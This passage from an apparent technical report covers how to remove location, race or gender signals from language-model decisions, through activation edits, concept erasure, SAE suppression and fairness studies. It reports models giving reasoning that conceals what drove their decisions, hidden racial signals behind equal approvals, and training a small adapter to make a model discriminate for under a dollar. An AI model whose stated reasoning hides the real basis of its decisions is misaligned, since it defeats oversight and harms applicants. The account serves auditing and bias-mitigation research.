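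In the running case, suppose that the main location feature adds 12 points to a Millside applicant's score and a second location feature adds 4. A counterweight subtracts half of the total, or 8 points, which leaves the same paired gap of 8 points as before. After the analysts suppress the main feature, the second still adds 4 points but the counterweight subtracts only 2, so the gap is 2. The gap has fallen by 6 points, although the main feature's contribution alone would suggest a drop of 12. If the analysts suppress both features, the counterweight subtracts nothing and the gap is zero.

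Compensation can restore a gap between the paired applications only by using location information that the edit left behind. If an edit made the model's representations of the Millside and Parkhill applications identical at every token, all later layers would have to treat them identically, whatever backups and counterweights they contained. Self-repair studies mostly measure how much of the original answer survives. This is different from measuring the gap, because a risk score could return to its old level through normalisation without depending on the district.

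Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure. The two results may be compatible, because Ahmad and colleagues replaced a signal with its opposite, which does not necessarily shrink the activations the way deleting it does. Their evidence comes from a single task with a one-word answer.

Whole layers can also oppose each other in this way. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of the seven model families they examined, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had just added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added part of it back, especially early in the network. They suggest this could explain why steering often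 needs such strong interventions. The next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced others, so the same location edit might have quite different effects if made one layer earlier or later.

#### Why repair is usually partial

A counterweight can restore at most what it was subtracting, and a backup may restore only part of the signal. Training also doesn't directly reward a model for withstanding an edit, since nobody edits its activations during training.

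It is less clear why models repair themselves. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several attention heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal in the activations that it is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job instead. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components by accident, which would favour networks that still work without them. Both ideas are speculative.

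Repair also varies widely from one text to the next, and Rushing and Nanda sometimes saw it exceed the original loss. An edit that halves the average paired gap could therefore have no effect for some applicants and overshoot for others.

Model size seems to matter too. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used sentences like the one about Mary and John to split the repair into its parts. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from backups, 0.32 from weaker suppression of the answer and the rest from normalisation. They then compared six Pythia models, which share the same training data, after removing heads worth 0.5 logits from each. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered slightly more than the entire loss. The largest, with 12 billion, was still down by 0.38 logits. Before the removal, the smallest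 model had suppressed the right answer much more strongly, so it had more suppression to release. A second model family showed the same trend. If the trend continues in today's much larger models, they would compensate less for an insurer's edit, but that is a long extrapolation from one task and old models.

Large models might also resist steering by correcting themselves partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) strengthened a feature unrelated to the question while a model was answering. In 3.8 percent of trials, Llama-3.3-70B broke off, started again and gave a better answer with the steering still on. Four smaller models did this less than 1 percent of the time. The result has little bearing on a model that outputs only a risk score, because it has no room for a second attempt. The steering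 in the experiment also added an irrelevant topic, which is an obvious mistake in the text, whereas suppressing location might leave nothing in the text to correct.

None of these studies suppressed a location feature. McGrath and colleagues left open whether networks restore missing features as well as missing contributions to the output. The 70 percent figure is therefore a good reason to measure compensation in an insurance model, but a poor estimate of how much there will be.

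### Relearning after further training

Suppression doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect after further training depends on whether the edit was on during that training. If it was on, the model could not learn to use the suppressed feature but could learn to rely more on any other features that carry location, much as refitting a linear formula moves a deleted factor's weight to its proxies. If the insurer turned the edit off for training and back on afterwards, the model may now represent location in directions that the old edit no longer matches.

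Models can relearn a concept after researchers delete the neurons most associated with it. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) deleted such neurons for people's names from DistilBERT, a small language model, and then retrained it. After eight rounds of retraining, neurons in the middle and later layers represented names again, and the concept was spread more evenly across those layers than before. If location behaved the same way, a second edit would need to change more places in the model than the first.

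Image generators provide a looser parallel. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested methods that stop a generator from producing a concept, such as an artist's style, and found that light retraining could bring the concept back. The paper argues that these methods block the concept only for a chosen set of prompts and leave the underlying representation intact. Similarly, if an insurer tuned its edit on addresses containing the word "Millside", the edit could block the location signal only for those addresses and leave the model's representation of the location intact.

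The retraining in the image study targeted the erased concept. An insurer retraining a model on claims would not be targeting location, so the training would encourage the model to use location only because it helps to predict claims.

### A mortgage model with equal approvals and a hidden difference

The study closest to the insurer's problem is about race in mortgage decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), working at the Bank of England, tested Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 48 layers. They invented 1,500 pairs of applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score range, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other had one associated with White Americans. The model could answer only "approve" or "deny".

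The model approved 27.27 percent of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13 percent of those with Black-associated names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the White-associated name and 10 the Black-associated one, so an audit of decisions would find nothing wrong.

#### The difference inside the network

Tripathy and Buckmann then took the activations at the last token and, for each layer, subtracted the average for White-associated names from the average for Black-associated names. The difference is a vector with a direction and a length. Its length rose from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the final one. They interpret this as a racial signal that the model amplifies and then cancels just before it answers.

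The difference was about 1 percent of the size of the activations both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked. It probably grew largely because the activations were getting larger overall. But the difference was present in most of the network, even though it hardly affected the decisions.

#### Adding the difference back

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the activations, one layer at a time. They used 100 new pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applicants with White-associated names. At the highest strength, pushing the activations for those 32 towards the average for Black-associated names at layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all the approvals into denials. The same push in early or late layers had little effect.

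Steering the model in the opposite direction on approved applicants with Black-associated names changed few decisions, and steering in either direction turned few denials into approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, which also approved the two groups at similar rates, steering worked best on applicants with Black-associated names and in later layers. Steering Llama-3.1-8B mostly made its output incoherent.

The difference from late layers also changed decisions when the researchers added it at layer 24. The version from layer 46 reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. The researchers conclude that the late difference is a real signal that the model has learned to ignore, not computational noise. It can affect decisions, but the comparison of strengths is misleading because the late version is a longer vector, so the same multiplier makes a larger change.

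These experiments show that the signal can change a decision, but not that the model normally relies on it. At a strength of 40, a difference of about 1 percent of the activations' size grows to roughly 40 percent, far more than any name would produce. If the model normally relied on the signal, more than 22 of the 1,500 pairs should have received different decisions.

A push that large might also have caused denials simply by disrupting the model. The researchers repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group, and the differences between those names reversed far fewer approvals. But those differences were also much smaller, and the paper reports no test with vectors scaled to the same length. An equally long push in the opposite direction left most approvals of applicants with Black-associated names in place, which is better evidence against simple disruption.

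An insurer could measure a paired gap close to zero even if the model still represents the forbidden fact and could use it under other conditions. An automated search also found alternative instructions that produced a racial gap without openly asking for one, though the size of the gap varied widely between runs.

The study did not test suppression. The model's decisions were equal across races before any edit, which Tripathy and Buckmann attribute to its training. That attribution is uncertain because the version without instruction training approved every application, so there was no earlier racial gap to compare with. Location might be easier or harder to revive after a feature edit than race was after this training.

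#### A search that found no race feature

The researchers also looked for features behind the difference. They applied SAEs at four layers and ranked the features by how strongly their activity was associated with the race of the name, after accounting for the financial details and the county. The top features had no apparent connection with race.

Tripathy and Buckmann found a direction that could change decisions when they subtracted the averages, but they found no recognisable feature for race with SAEs. Race may be spread over many entries, or the SAEs may have been too small. They tried only SAEs with about 16,000 entries, whereas the largest one trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million. A difference of about 1 percent could also lie in the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. An insurer that ran the same SAE search for location and found nothing would therefore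 have little reason to conclude that its model ignores the district.

#### Retraining a tiny part of the model

Finally, Tripathy and Buckmann trained the model to deny applicants with Black-associated names while keeping its approval rate for the others. They trained only 5,888 parameters, added to one layer of the 12-billion-parameter model, on 500 pairs of applications. The training created a large gap between the two groups on new applications with different names, and the computing cost less than a dollar.

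The experiment shows that someone could deliberately make the model discriminate with little training. It is weaker evidence that an old bias returned, because the training targeted exactly this behaviour. It would have been useful to also train the model to deny applicants on some arbitrary basis, such as the first letter of their name. If that had taken just as little training, the result would be better evidence that the model learns any rule easily than that it has a hidden racial bias.

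The same effect can occur by accident. Qi and colleagues (2024), cited by Tripathy and Buckmann, found that retraining a model for an unrelated purpose can weaken its safety training. Retraining on claims falls between the deliberate and accidental cases, because no one is trying to make the model penalise Millside, but penalising it may reduce the model's error on the claims data.

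## Wider edits that remove more than one feature

If a model represents location along many directions, suppressing one feature leaves the other directions in place, so an insurer may want to remove them all. The insurer can find these directions by training probes to predict applicants' districts, without relying on the labels of SAE features.

### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced an iterative method in *Null It Out*. Analysts first train a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it uses only one direction. If the probe can distinguish Millside applicants from Parkhill ones, the analysts project out that direction. They then train a new probe on what remains. This usually finds another direction that predicts the district, though less well, which they also project out. They stop when new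 probes do no better than guessing.

The researchers tried to remove gender from word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent words, using this method. Before the edit, a linear classifier separated words associated with men from words associated with women with 100 percent accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 54.4 percent after ten rounds and 49.3 percent after 35. Removing ten directions that people had picked by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she", only lowered it to 80.7 percent. An analyst who picks SAE entries by their labels is also choosing directions that look right to a person, and may miss the less obvious ones.

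Each round also removes whatever else lies along the same direction. To hide gender in biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 probes on activations from BERT, an older Google language model with only 768 numbers per token. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection based on the difference between the two groups' average activations protects about as well against linear probes as 35 rounds do, and disturbs the remaining activations less.

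### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* shows that if both districts have the same average activations, no linear probe can predict an applicant's district better than one that gives everyone the same answer. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, so equal average activations give both districts the same average score. Replacing every applicant's score with that average never increases the expected loss, provided the loss is convex, as the usual losses for training linear probes are. If the average activations differ at all, some linear probe can do better than a constant answer.

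The task is then to make the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For two districts, d is the difference between their average activations, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. The edit is:

x′ = x − d × [d · Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [d · Σ⁻¹d]

The fraction estimates how far an application leans towards Millside, allowing for correlations among the activations, and the formula subtracts d multiplied by this fraction. If half of the applicants live in each district, the fraction averages ½ for Millside and −½ for Parkhill, so the average activations for both districts move to μ. With k districts, LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions. In a test with 18 parts of speech, it removed 17, while twenty rounds of the iterative method removed 360 and still left some of the information.

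The guarantee is that, on the data used to fit the edit, no linear probe has a lower convex loss than a constant guess. It covers only the layer and tokens that the analysts edited, and does not extend to new applicants or to nonlinear methods of reading the layer.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the last two gaps with photographs of faces, four image models and 85 pairs of attributes. It used AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random person who has the attribute above one who doesn't, where 0.5 is guessing. After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. On new photographs, it scored between 0.538 and 0.554, while a small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear too, so a linear probe's failure to find the district is weak evidence that those layers can't use it.

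Editing every layer blocks more of the routes by which a model could use location, but it can also make the model worse at predicting text. When *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA-30B, the model's error in predicting text rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no effect. Removing location would probably do less harm, because location matters in far fewer sentences than parts of speech do.

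### Blocking nonlinear probes

Nonlinear erasers try to remove every statistical link between the activations and the concept. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a network to rewrite the activations. The training penalises any correlation between smooth functions of the activations and smooth functions of the concept, and rewards keeping information about the task. Because these two goals conflict, the method works in many small steps. They report that earlier nonlinear methods left gender partly recoverable, and that erasure reduces accuracy less when the activations come from a more capable model.

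In 2025, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* called the problem of nonlinear erasure largely open. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) has since offered a guarantee, but it holds only under conditions on the whole population, which an insurer would have to check. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can block every nonlinear reader without damaging the activations, unless the analyst knows in detail how the data were generated.

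An eraser that rewrites the activations suits a separate classifier trained on its output. It is harder to use inside a language model, because the remaining layers were trained on the original activations and would probably need retraining.

### How erasing location distorts building age

A perfect eraser would still create a problem for an insurer, because location is correlated with facts that the insurer may use. In the earlier two-district example, the score was 2g + h, where g is 1 for Millside and h is 1 for an old house. In Millside, 80 percent of houses were old, compared with 20 percent in Parkhill.

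Suppose g and h are the model's only two activations. The districts' averages differ by 1 in g and 0.6 in h, so LEACE has to equalise both. It sets g to 0.5 for everyone, lowers h by 0.3 for every Millside house and raises it by 0.3 for every Parkhill house. The area gap falls from 2.6 to 0. But an old house now scores 1.7 in Millside and 2.3 in Parkhill, so the paired gap is −0.6, and the penalty for living in Millside has become a discount.

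The discount arises because the edit treats the real difference in housing as part of location. Averaged over both districts, old houses now score only 0.64 more than newer ones, although age itself adds 1 to the expected cost. The same problem would affect flood exposure if Millside lay along a river. Making average flood exposure equal in the two districts would make riverside houses look safer than they are, and an insurer selling separate flood cover would undercharge the people most likely to claim.

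Every applicant's district can also still be identified from the edited h in this example, because no value occurs in both districts. The edited h is −0.3 or 0.7 in Millside and 0.3 or 1.3 in Parkhill. Even a cut-off at zero labels 60 percent of applicants correctly. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

Ravfogel and colleagues removed race from a classifier of positive and negative tweets, and accuracy fell more when race and sentiment were more strongly correlated. When half of the positive tweets came from Black users, accuracy fell from 76 to 75 percent. When 80 percent did, it fell from 84 to 67 percent, though the gap between the racial groups also shrank, from 0.45 to 0.15.

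He and colleagues prove that the conflict is general. If the approved factor and the district are associated, an edit can hide the district from linear probes both overall and among applicants with the same approved factor only if it also removes the linear signal for that factor. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes an edit that protects the approved factor's covariance with the activations. He and colleagues show that the conflict also applies to this edit. In their medical test, the results for linear classifiers retrained after this edit differed by at most 0.009 from the results after LEACE.

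### Erasing location only among similar houses

The obvious remedy is for the analysts to look at how Millside and Parkhill differ among old houses, then among newer ones, and remove only those differences. Ravfogel and colleagues used an early version of this method. They noticed that gender could be undetectable across a whole dataset but still detectable among nurses, so in each round they trained the probe on people from a single profession.

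He and colleagues turned the idea into a closed-form method called TC-LEACE and tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The approved task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the information to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube. Of the images with a tube, 88 percent showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without. The table gives AUROC for one of the models they tested.

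| Reading | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis, better of a linear probe and a small network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost under LEACE and hid the tube about as well, though neither method hid it well from the small network. In the face photographs, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly linked, TC-LEACE's advantage was much smaller and did not pass the study's statistical test. For an insurer, conditional erasure therefore matters most for factors that are closely correlated with location.

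A third method performed worse than no edit. It subtracted the overall average difference between patients with and without a tube, including the part that came from the diagnosis, much as LEACE gave Millside a discount. A small network could then detect the tube better among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC 0.066 to 0.142 higher.

#### What replaces the erased signal

Conditional erasure has a weakness that matters more in insurance than in medicine. In the two-district example, TC-LEACE leaves h alone and replaces g with the probability that a house of that age is in Millside, which is 0.8 for old houses and 0.2 for newer ones. It uses these values because they remove the difference between districts, among houses of the same age, with the smallest change to the activations.

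| Edit | Old house, Millside | Newer house, Millside | Old house, Parkhill | Newer house, Parkhill | Paired gap | Area gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.6 |
| LEACE | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| TC-LEACE | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.32 |
| g set to its average | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

TC-LEACE gives exactly the same scores as refitting the formula without the district, so owners of old houses in Parkhill again pay for Millside's losses. He and colleagues treat this kind of inference as permitted, since anyone who knows the diagnosis can already guess whether the patient has a tube. An insurer can't take the same view, because a charge for probably living in Millside is a proxy effect. Setting g to its average changes the activations more than TC-LEACE does but gives the discrimination-free ranking. The insurer therefore needs to check what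 an edit puts in place of location as well as what it removes. A real network is not a simple sum, and nobody has tested which of these results its score would resemble.

Like the discrimination-free price, conditional erasure needs examples of every combination. The X-ray study had only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung for fitting each edit, and in that group a linear probe detected the tube better after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608). The number of groups also grows quickly as factors are added. He and colleagues conditioned on one factor at a time, but ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 groups, even before each is divided by district.

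### Removing a set of SAE features

An insurer can also suppress many SAE entries at once, chosen by their effect on a classifier. The standard test uses Bias in Bios, a collection of about 393,000 online biographies labelled with gender and profession. A model has to name the profession without relying on gender.

On this task, *LEACE* measured how much more often the classifier identified people's professions correctly for one gender than for the other. Erasing gender from BERT's activations reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. When the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose again to 0.158. The guarantee still held because it concerns men and women overall, whereas the gap compares men and women in the same profession.

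Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAE features instead. For each pair of professions, they trained a classifier on misleading data, such as only male professors and only female nurses. They trained a second classifier to predict gender, found the 20 SAE features that contributed most to its predictions, and set those features to zero. They then retrained the profession classifier and tested it on balanced data. They scored the result on a scale where 0 means the edit achieved nothing and 1 means the classifier did as well as one trained on balanced data.

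The best score was 0.066, for professors and nurses. For architects and journalists it was 0.013. If the misleading data had lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points, a score of 0.066 would mean recovering about 2 of those points. The model had only 70 million parameters, and a larger one might give better results, but these results offer little support for removing a list of entries and assuming that the concept is gone.

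Duplicate features may be part of the difficulty. Gadgil and colleagues combined eight SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, and the combination scored lower than one large SAE. They suggest that the combined list contained more than 20 versions of the same gender features, so removing 20 left some in place. The best scores came from eight SAEs trained in sequence, each on what the previous ones had failed to reconstruct. An insurer that removes only 20 location features could likewise leave near-copies of "high-risk districts" in place.

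#### Selecting features, then projecting

Zeroing features also removes useful information that they encode alongside the unwanted concept. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) argue that SAE features for gender in photographs represent something like "human and male" or "human and female". Their method selects the 16 features that vary most between the groups and trains a classifier to weight them. It then combines the features' encoder weights into a single direction. The shared "human" part largely cancels out, leaving a direction that mostly represents gender, which the method projects out.

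The test used a model that retrieves photographs matching a description. The table shows how much the gender mix of the retrieved photographs differed from that of the whole collection, and the AUROC for hair colour in the group where the model did worst.

| Edit | Gender imbalance | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Selected features set to zero | 0.061 | 0.528 |
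| All selected directions projected out | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| One combined direction projected out | 0.079 | 0.752 |

The combined direction kept nearly all the accuracy but removed only 30 percent of the imbalance. The paper's headline improvement, a factor of up to 3.2 over ordinary SAE use, is relative to a version that had more than doubled the imbalance. Cancelling the part that two features share is still attractive for insurance. If one feature represents terraced houses in Millside and another terraced houses in Parkhill, their difference would isolate the district and leave the building type alone. However, the combining step works only for two groups at a time, and Bărbălau and colleagues warn that reducing one bias can amplify another.

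### Suppressing features during fine-tuning

An insurer could guard against relearning by keeping the suppression on while it trains the model on claims. Mu and Chen (2026) did this in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* with models that read hospital discharge notes and predict whether the patient will die within 30 days. The models could pick up on templates, separators and other formatting that has nothing to do with the patient's health.

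The researchers had another language model label the SAE features three times. They suppressed the features that it labelled every time as both artefacts of formatting or anonymisation and unrelated to mortality. They set these features to zero at one layer, froze everything up to that layer, and trained the layers above. Freezing the lower layers stops the features from drifting from the directions that the edit removes.

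In ClinicalBERT, the edit near the top of the network raised AUROC from 0.832 with ordinary training to 0.858. Suppressing the same number of features related to mortality made predictions worse, so the choice of features mattered. But deleting the artefacts from the text before training, which requires no SAE, gave almost the same AUROC, 0.855. In a second model, the edit at a middle layer lowered AUROC slightly, from 0.856 to 0.852.

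The gains probably wouldn't carry over to location, because location helps predict claims, whereas formatting is mostly noise and a model predicts better without it. Mu and Chen did not test whether their models recovered the suppressed information from other features. They also warn that features classed as artefacts may carry valid clinical information, and recommend that experts review the list.

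### Models that can use only approved concepts

An insurer can list what a model may use, rather than what it may not, and build the model so that nothing else affects the decision. Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, tried this with accident descriptions from a global motor insurer. The model classified the insured driver as liable, not liable or partly liable.

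The model could use eight concepts, such as whether the insured driver was at fault and whether the other driver took defensive action. Two outside companies marked these concepts in 2,000 descriptions, and the researchers averaged the marked examples of each concept to get its prototype. For a new description, the model compares every sentence with every prototype and keeps the highest similarity for each concept. It multiplies these eight scores by a set of weights to reach its decision. An industry expert chose the sign of each weight, and training could change only its size.

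Accuracy fell from 68.68 percent for the unrestricted model to 60.75 percent for the restricted one. On a public set of beer reviews, it fell from 84.16 to 77.41 percent, making the average loss across the two datasets 7.34 points. Some of the loss may reflect poor concept recognition rather than the restriction. The right concept had the highest score for only 45.9 percent of the marked insurance sentences, though the two companies agreed with each other only 61.2 percent of the time.

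#### Leakage through approved concepts

Unapproved information can still reach the final answer through the concept scores. Each score is a number with decimals, and training adjusts it partly to predict the final answer. A score for "roof in poor condition" could therefore be slightly higher when a sentence also mentions Millside. Kenny and Shah did not test for this. However, when the model read the whole description before scoring its sentences, accuracy recovered to 66.28 percent, while the share of sentences with the right concept on top fell to 19.8 percent. This suggests that the scores carried information beyond their named concepts, though some of it may have been legitimate context from other sentences.

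Vague concepts make leakage easier. "Insured driver liable" is nearly the verdict, so almost anything that affects the verdict can affect that score. Kenny and Shah chose such broad concepts to help the model generalise. A home insurer would do better with "roof more than 20 years old" than with "poor general condition". It could also round each score to yes or no, so that the score can carry less additional information.

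Even a perfectly accurate concept reveals something about location. In a formula from He et al., the highest possible AUROC for a single yes-or-no factor is ½ plus half the difference between the factor's rates in the two groups. In the two-district example, building age alone ranks a Millside applicant above a Parkhill one 80 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Fixing only the signs of the weights would not stop the model from using this information, because training on claims could still raise the weight on old housing from 1 to 2.2. The insurer would also have to set the sizes of the weights, using an analysis of claims that includes the district.

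## Experiments on removing race and gender from model decisions

Most tests of concept erasure train a separate classifier on the edited activations. Five studies come closer to the insurer's problem because they edited a language model and then examined its own answers. The tasks involved hiring, university admissions, patients, job stereotypes and multiple-choice questions. The studies tried to remove race, gender or another social category, but none tried to remove an applicant's district.

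### Hiring decisions under realistic prompts

The clearest success is in hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview applicants for IT jobs. They changed only the name and pronouns on about 110 real résumés, so that the same résumé seemed to come from a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against discrimination.

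With a short prompt, the four open models in the study had average racial gaps of 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. With these details, the average gap in favour of Black applicants was 11.6 points in Mistral Small 24B and 10.3 in Gemma-3 12B. Three commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

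Tripathy and Buckmann also tested Gemma-3 12B and found its mortgage approvals almost equal for Black-associated and White-associated names. The model's racial gap therefore depends heavily on the task and the surrounding wording. An insurer could find no location effect when the prompt contains only an application form, then create one by adding the underwriting manual.

The models' written reasoning did not show that race or gender affected their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one pair, it praised one candidate's military background and counted the same background against the other.

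#### Moving activations to the midpoint

To find a direction for race, Karvonen and Marks ran the models on a separate set of short invented scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, with Black and White versions. They subtracted one group's average activations from the other's, divided each number by its usual spread, and scaled the result to length 1. They found a direction for gender in the same way. The edit is:

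x′ = x − (x·u − b)u

Here u is the direction and b is the point halfway between the two groups' averages along it. The edit sets every application's value along u to b, which is typical of neither group. The researchers made this edit at every token in every layer. In early trials, setting the value to zero instead worked in two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

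The table shows gaps in interview rates, averaged across the four instructions and calculated from the study's detailed results. A positive gap is in favour of Black applicants or historically Black colleges.

| Model | Names, before | Names, after | Colleges, before | Colleges, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.9 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
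| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

According to the paper, the edit always brought bias below 2.5 percent. That is true of these averages but not of every prompt, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With one instruction in the college test, a racial gap of 4.5 points remained, now in favour of White applicants. Gemma-3 12B's gender gap grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points under one instruction. Each group had only about 222 decisions, so a 1-point gap is about two résumés, and the smaller remaining gaps could easily be chance. The fall from 11.6 points to under 1 is far too large to be chance.

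#### Colleges in place of names

In the test most relevant to proxies, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added one line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. They paired a historically Black college with a mostly White one of similar academic standing in the same city, matching Howard with Georgetown and Morehouse with Emory. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. The edit removed most of this preference too, although its directions came from texts unrelated to these colleges.

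The researchers acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and region. They argue that an edit aimed at race would not have closed the gap unless the models were using the college as a clue to race. This is a good argument, but an edit to every layer might shrink many kinds of preference at once, so a comparison with edits along random directions would have strengthened it.

Removing names is not enough. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés set in Singapore. The models could infer ethnicity from languages spoken and gender from hobbies, and both affected hiring outcomes. Asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes increased it. A language model wrote these résumés with conspicuous cues, so real ones may produce smaller gaps. For the insurer, the college result is a reason to hope that an edit fitted on addresses would also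 stop the model from inferring Millside from the old tram depot.

#### Effects on everyone's chances

Closing the gap changed how many people got interviews. With the realistic prompt, Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate rose from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. Before the edit, the model accepted about 48 percent of White applicants and 59 percent of Black applicants. Afterwards it accepted 67 percent of both. Correcting bias can't explain this increase, because the new rate is higher than either group's original rate, though Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to that correction. Mistral's overall rate fell from 39.7 to 32.9 percent.

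The models lost little general ability. MMLU scores fell by half a point or less in Gemma-2 27B and Mistral, by 1.1 points in Gemma-3 27B, and by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B.

The study suggests that such an edit generalises better than fine-tuning, but did not compare the two. Replying to a reader, an author confirmed this and agreed that the comparison would be worth running. The author doubted that fine-tuning on the same invented scenarios would work, because the models already treated the groups equally there, so training would have nothing to correct. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how the edit compares with fine-tuning on harder examples.

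### A race subspace learned from decisions

A subspace that controls a decision under one prompt may not control it under another. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested this with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models made university admissions and hiring decisions based on a few qualifications and a name suggesting that the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White.

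The bias score measures how much a decision varies with the race suggested by the applicant's name when the qualifications stay the same. It runs from 0, for no variation, to 50, when two of the four racial groups are always accepted and the other two always rejected. A model that rejects everyone also scores 0, so the score is only meaningful alongside the acceptance rate. Under several instructions against discrimination, the score was low because the models gave nearly every applicant the same decision. Gemma rejected every job applicant, while Llama accepted nearly all of them. A simple request not to discriminate raised Gemma's score in admissions from 13.5 to 19.6.

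To find the subspace, the researchers copied part of one applicant's activations into the run for another. They trained the subspace so that this would change the decision as if only the name had changed. For Gemma, the best subspace did this in about 85 percent of admissions cases. It was at the last token of a middle layer and had 500 dimensions out of 2,048. The researchers then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races.

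| Subspace fitted on | Used on | Bias before | Bias after | Change in acceptance, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5.0 |
| Hiring | Hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | +2.3 |
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4.3 |
| Admissions in sentences | Admissions as a list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37.2 |
| Admissions as a list | Admissions in sentences | 10.9 | 6.4 | +2.1 |
| Race suggested by name | Race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | +20.5 |

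Gemma's bias fell by 57 percent in admissions and 38 percent in hiring. Projecting out the subspace entirely did better in admissions, with a score of 2.6, but in hiring it made the model reject everyone. Projecting out 500 random dimensions had the same effect in both tasks. The subspace took up a quarter of the activations, so removing it probably destroyed much more than information about race.

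Llama's results were worse. Averaging cut its admissions bias score by about a third, from 14.2 to 9.6, but reversed the original order, so that White applicants did best and Asian applicants worst. In hiring, averaging raised the bias score from 26.8 to 37.8. White applicants' acceptance rate rose from 50 to 84.5 percent, while Asian applicants' fell from 83 to about 20 percent.

#### Transfer to other tasks and prompts

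In the transfer from admissions to hiring, removing random dimensions at the same layer also brought the bias score down to 4.0, with a similar rise in acceptance, so removing the race subspace accounts for only part of the improvement. When Nguyen and Tan presented the same facts as a bulleted list, the bias score fell mainly because Gemma now rejected almost everyone. An edit fitted on lists did help with sentences, and they have no explanation for the difference.

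White applicants did best when only their names suggested race, but far worse than the others when the prompt stated it. The edit narrowed that gap, but so did replacing the whole layer's activations with an average, which removes every difference between applicants at that point. Llama's subspace did not transfer usefully to any new setting.

An insurer that fits an edit to applications written as paragraphs therefore can't assume the edit will work on applications submitted through a web form. The models were very small, though, and larger ones may represent an applicant's race or district more consistently across formats.

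### Suppressing race features in clinical notes

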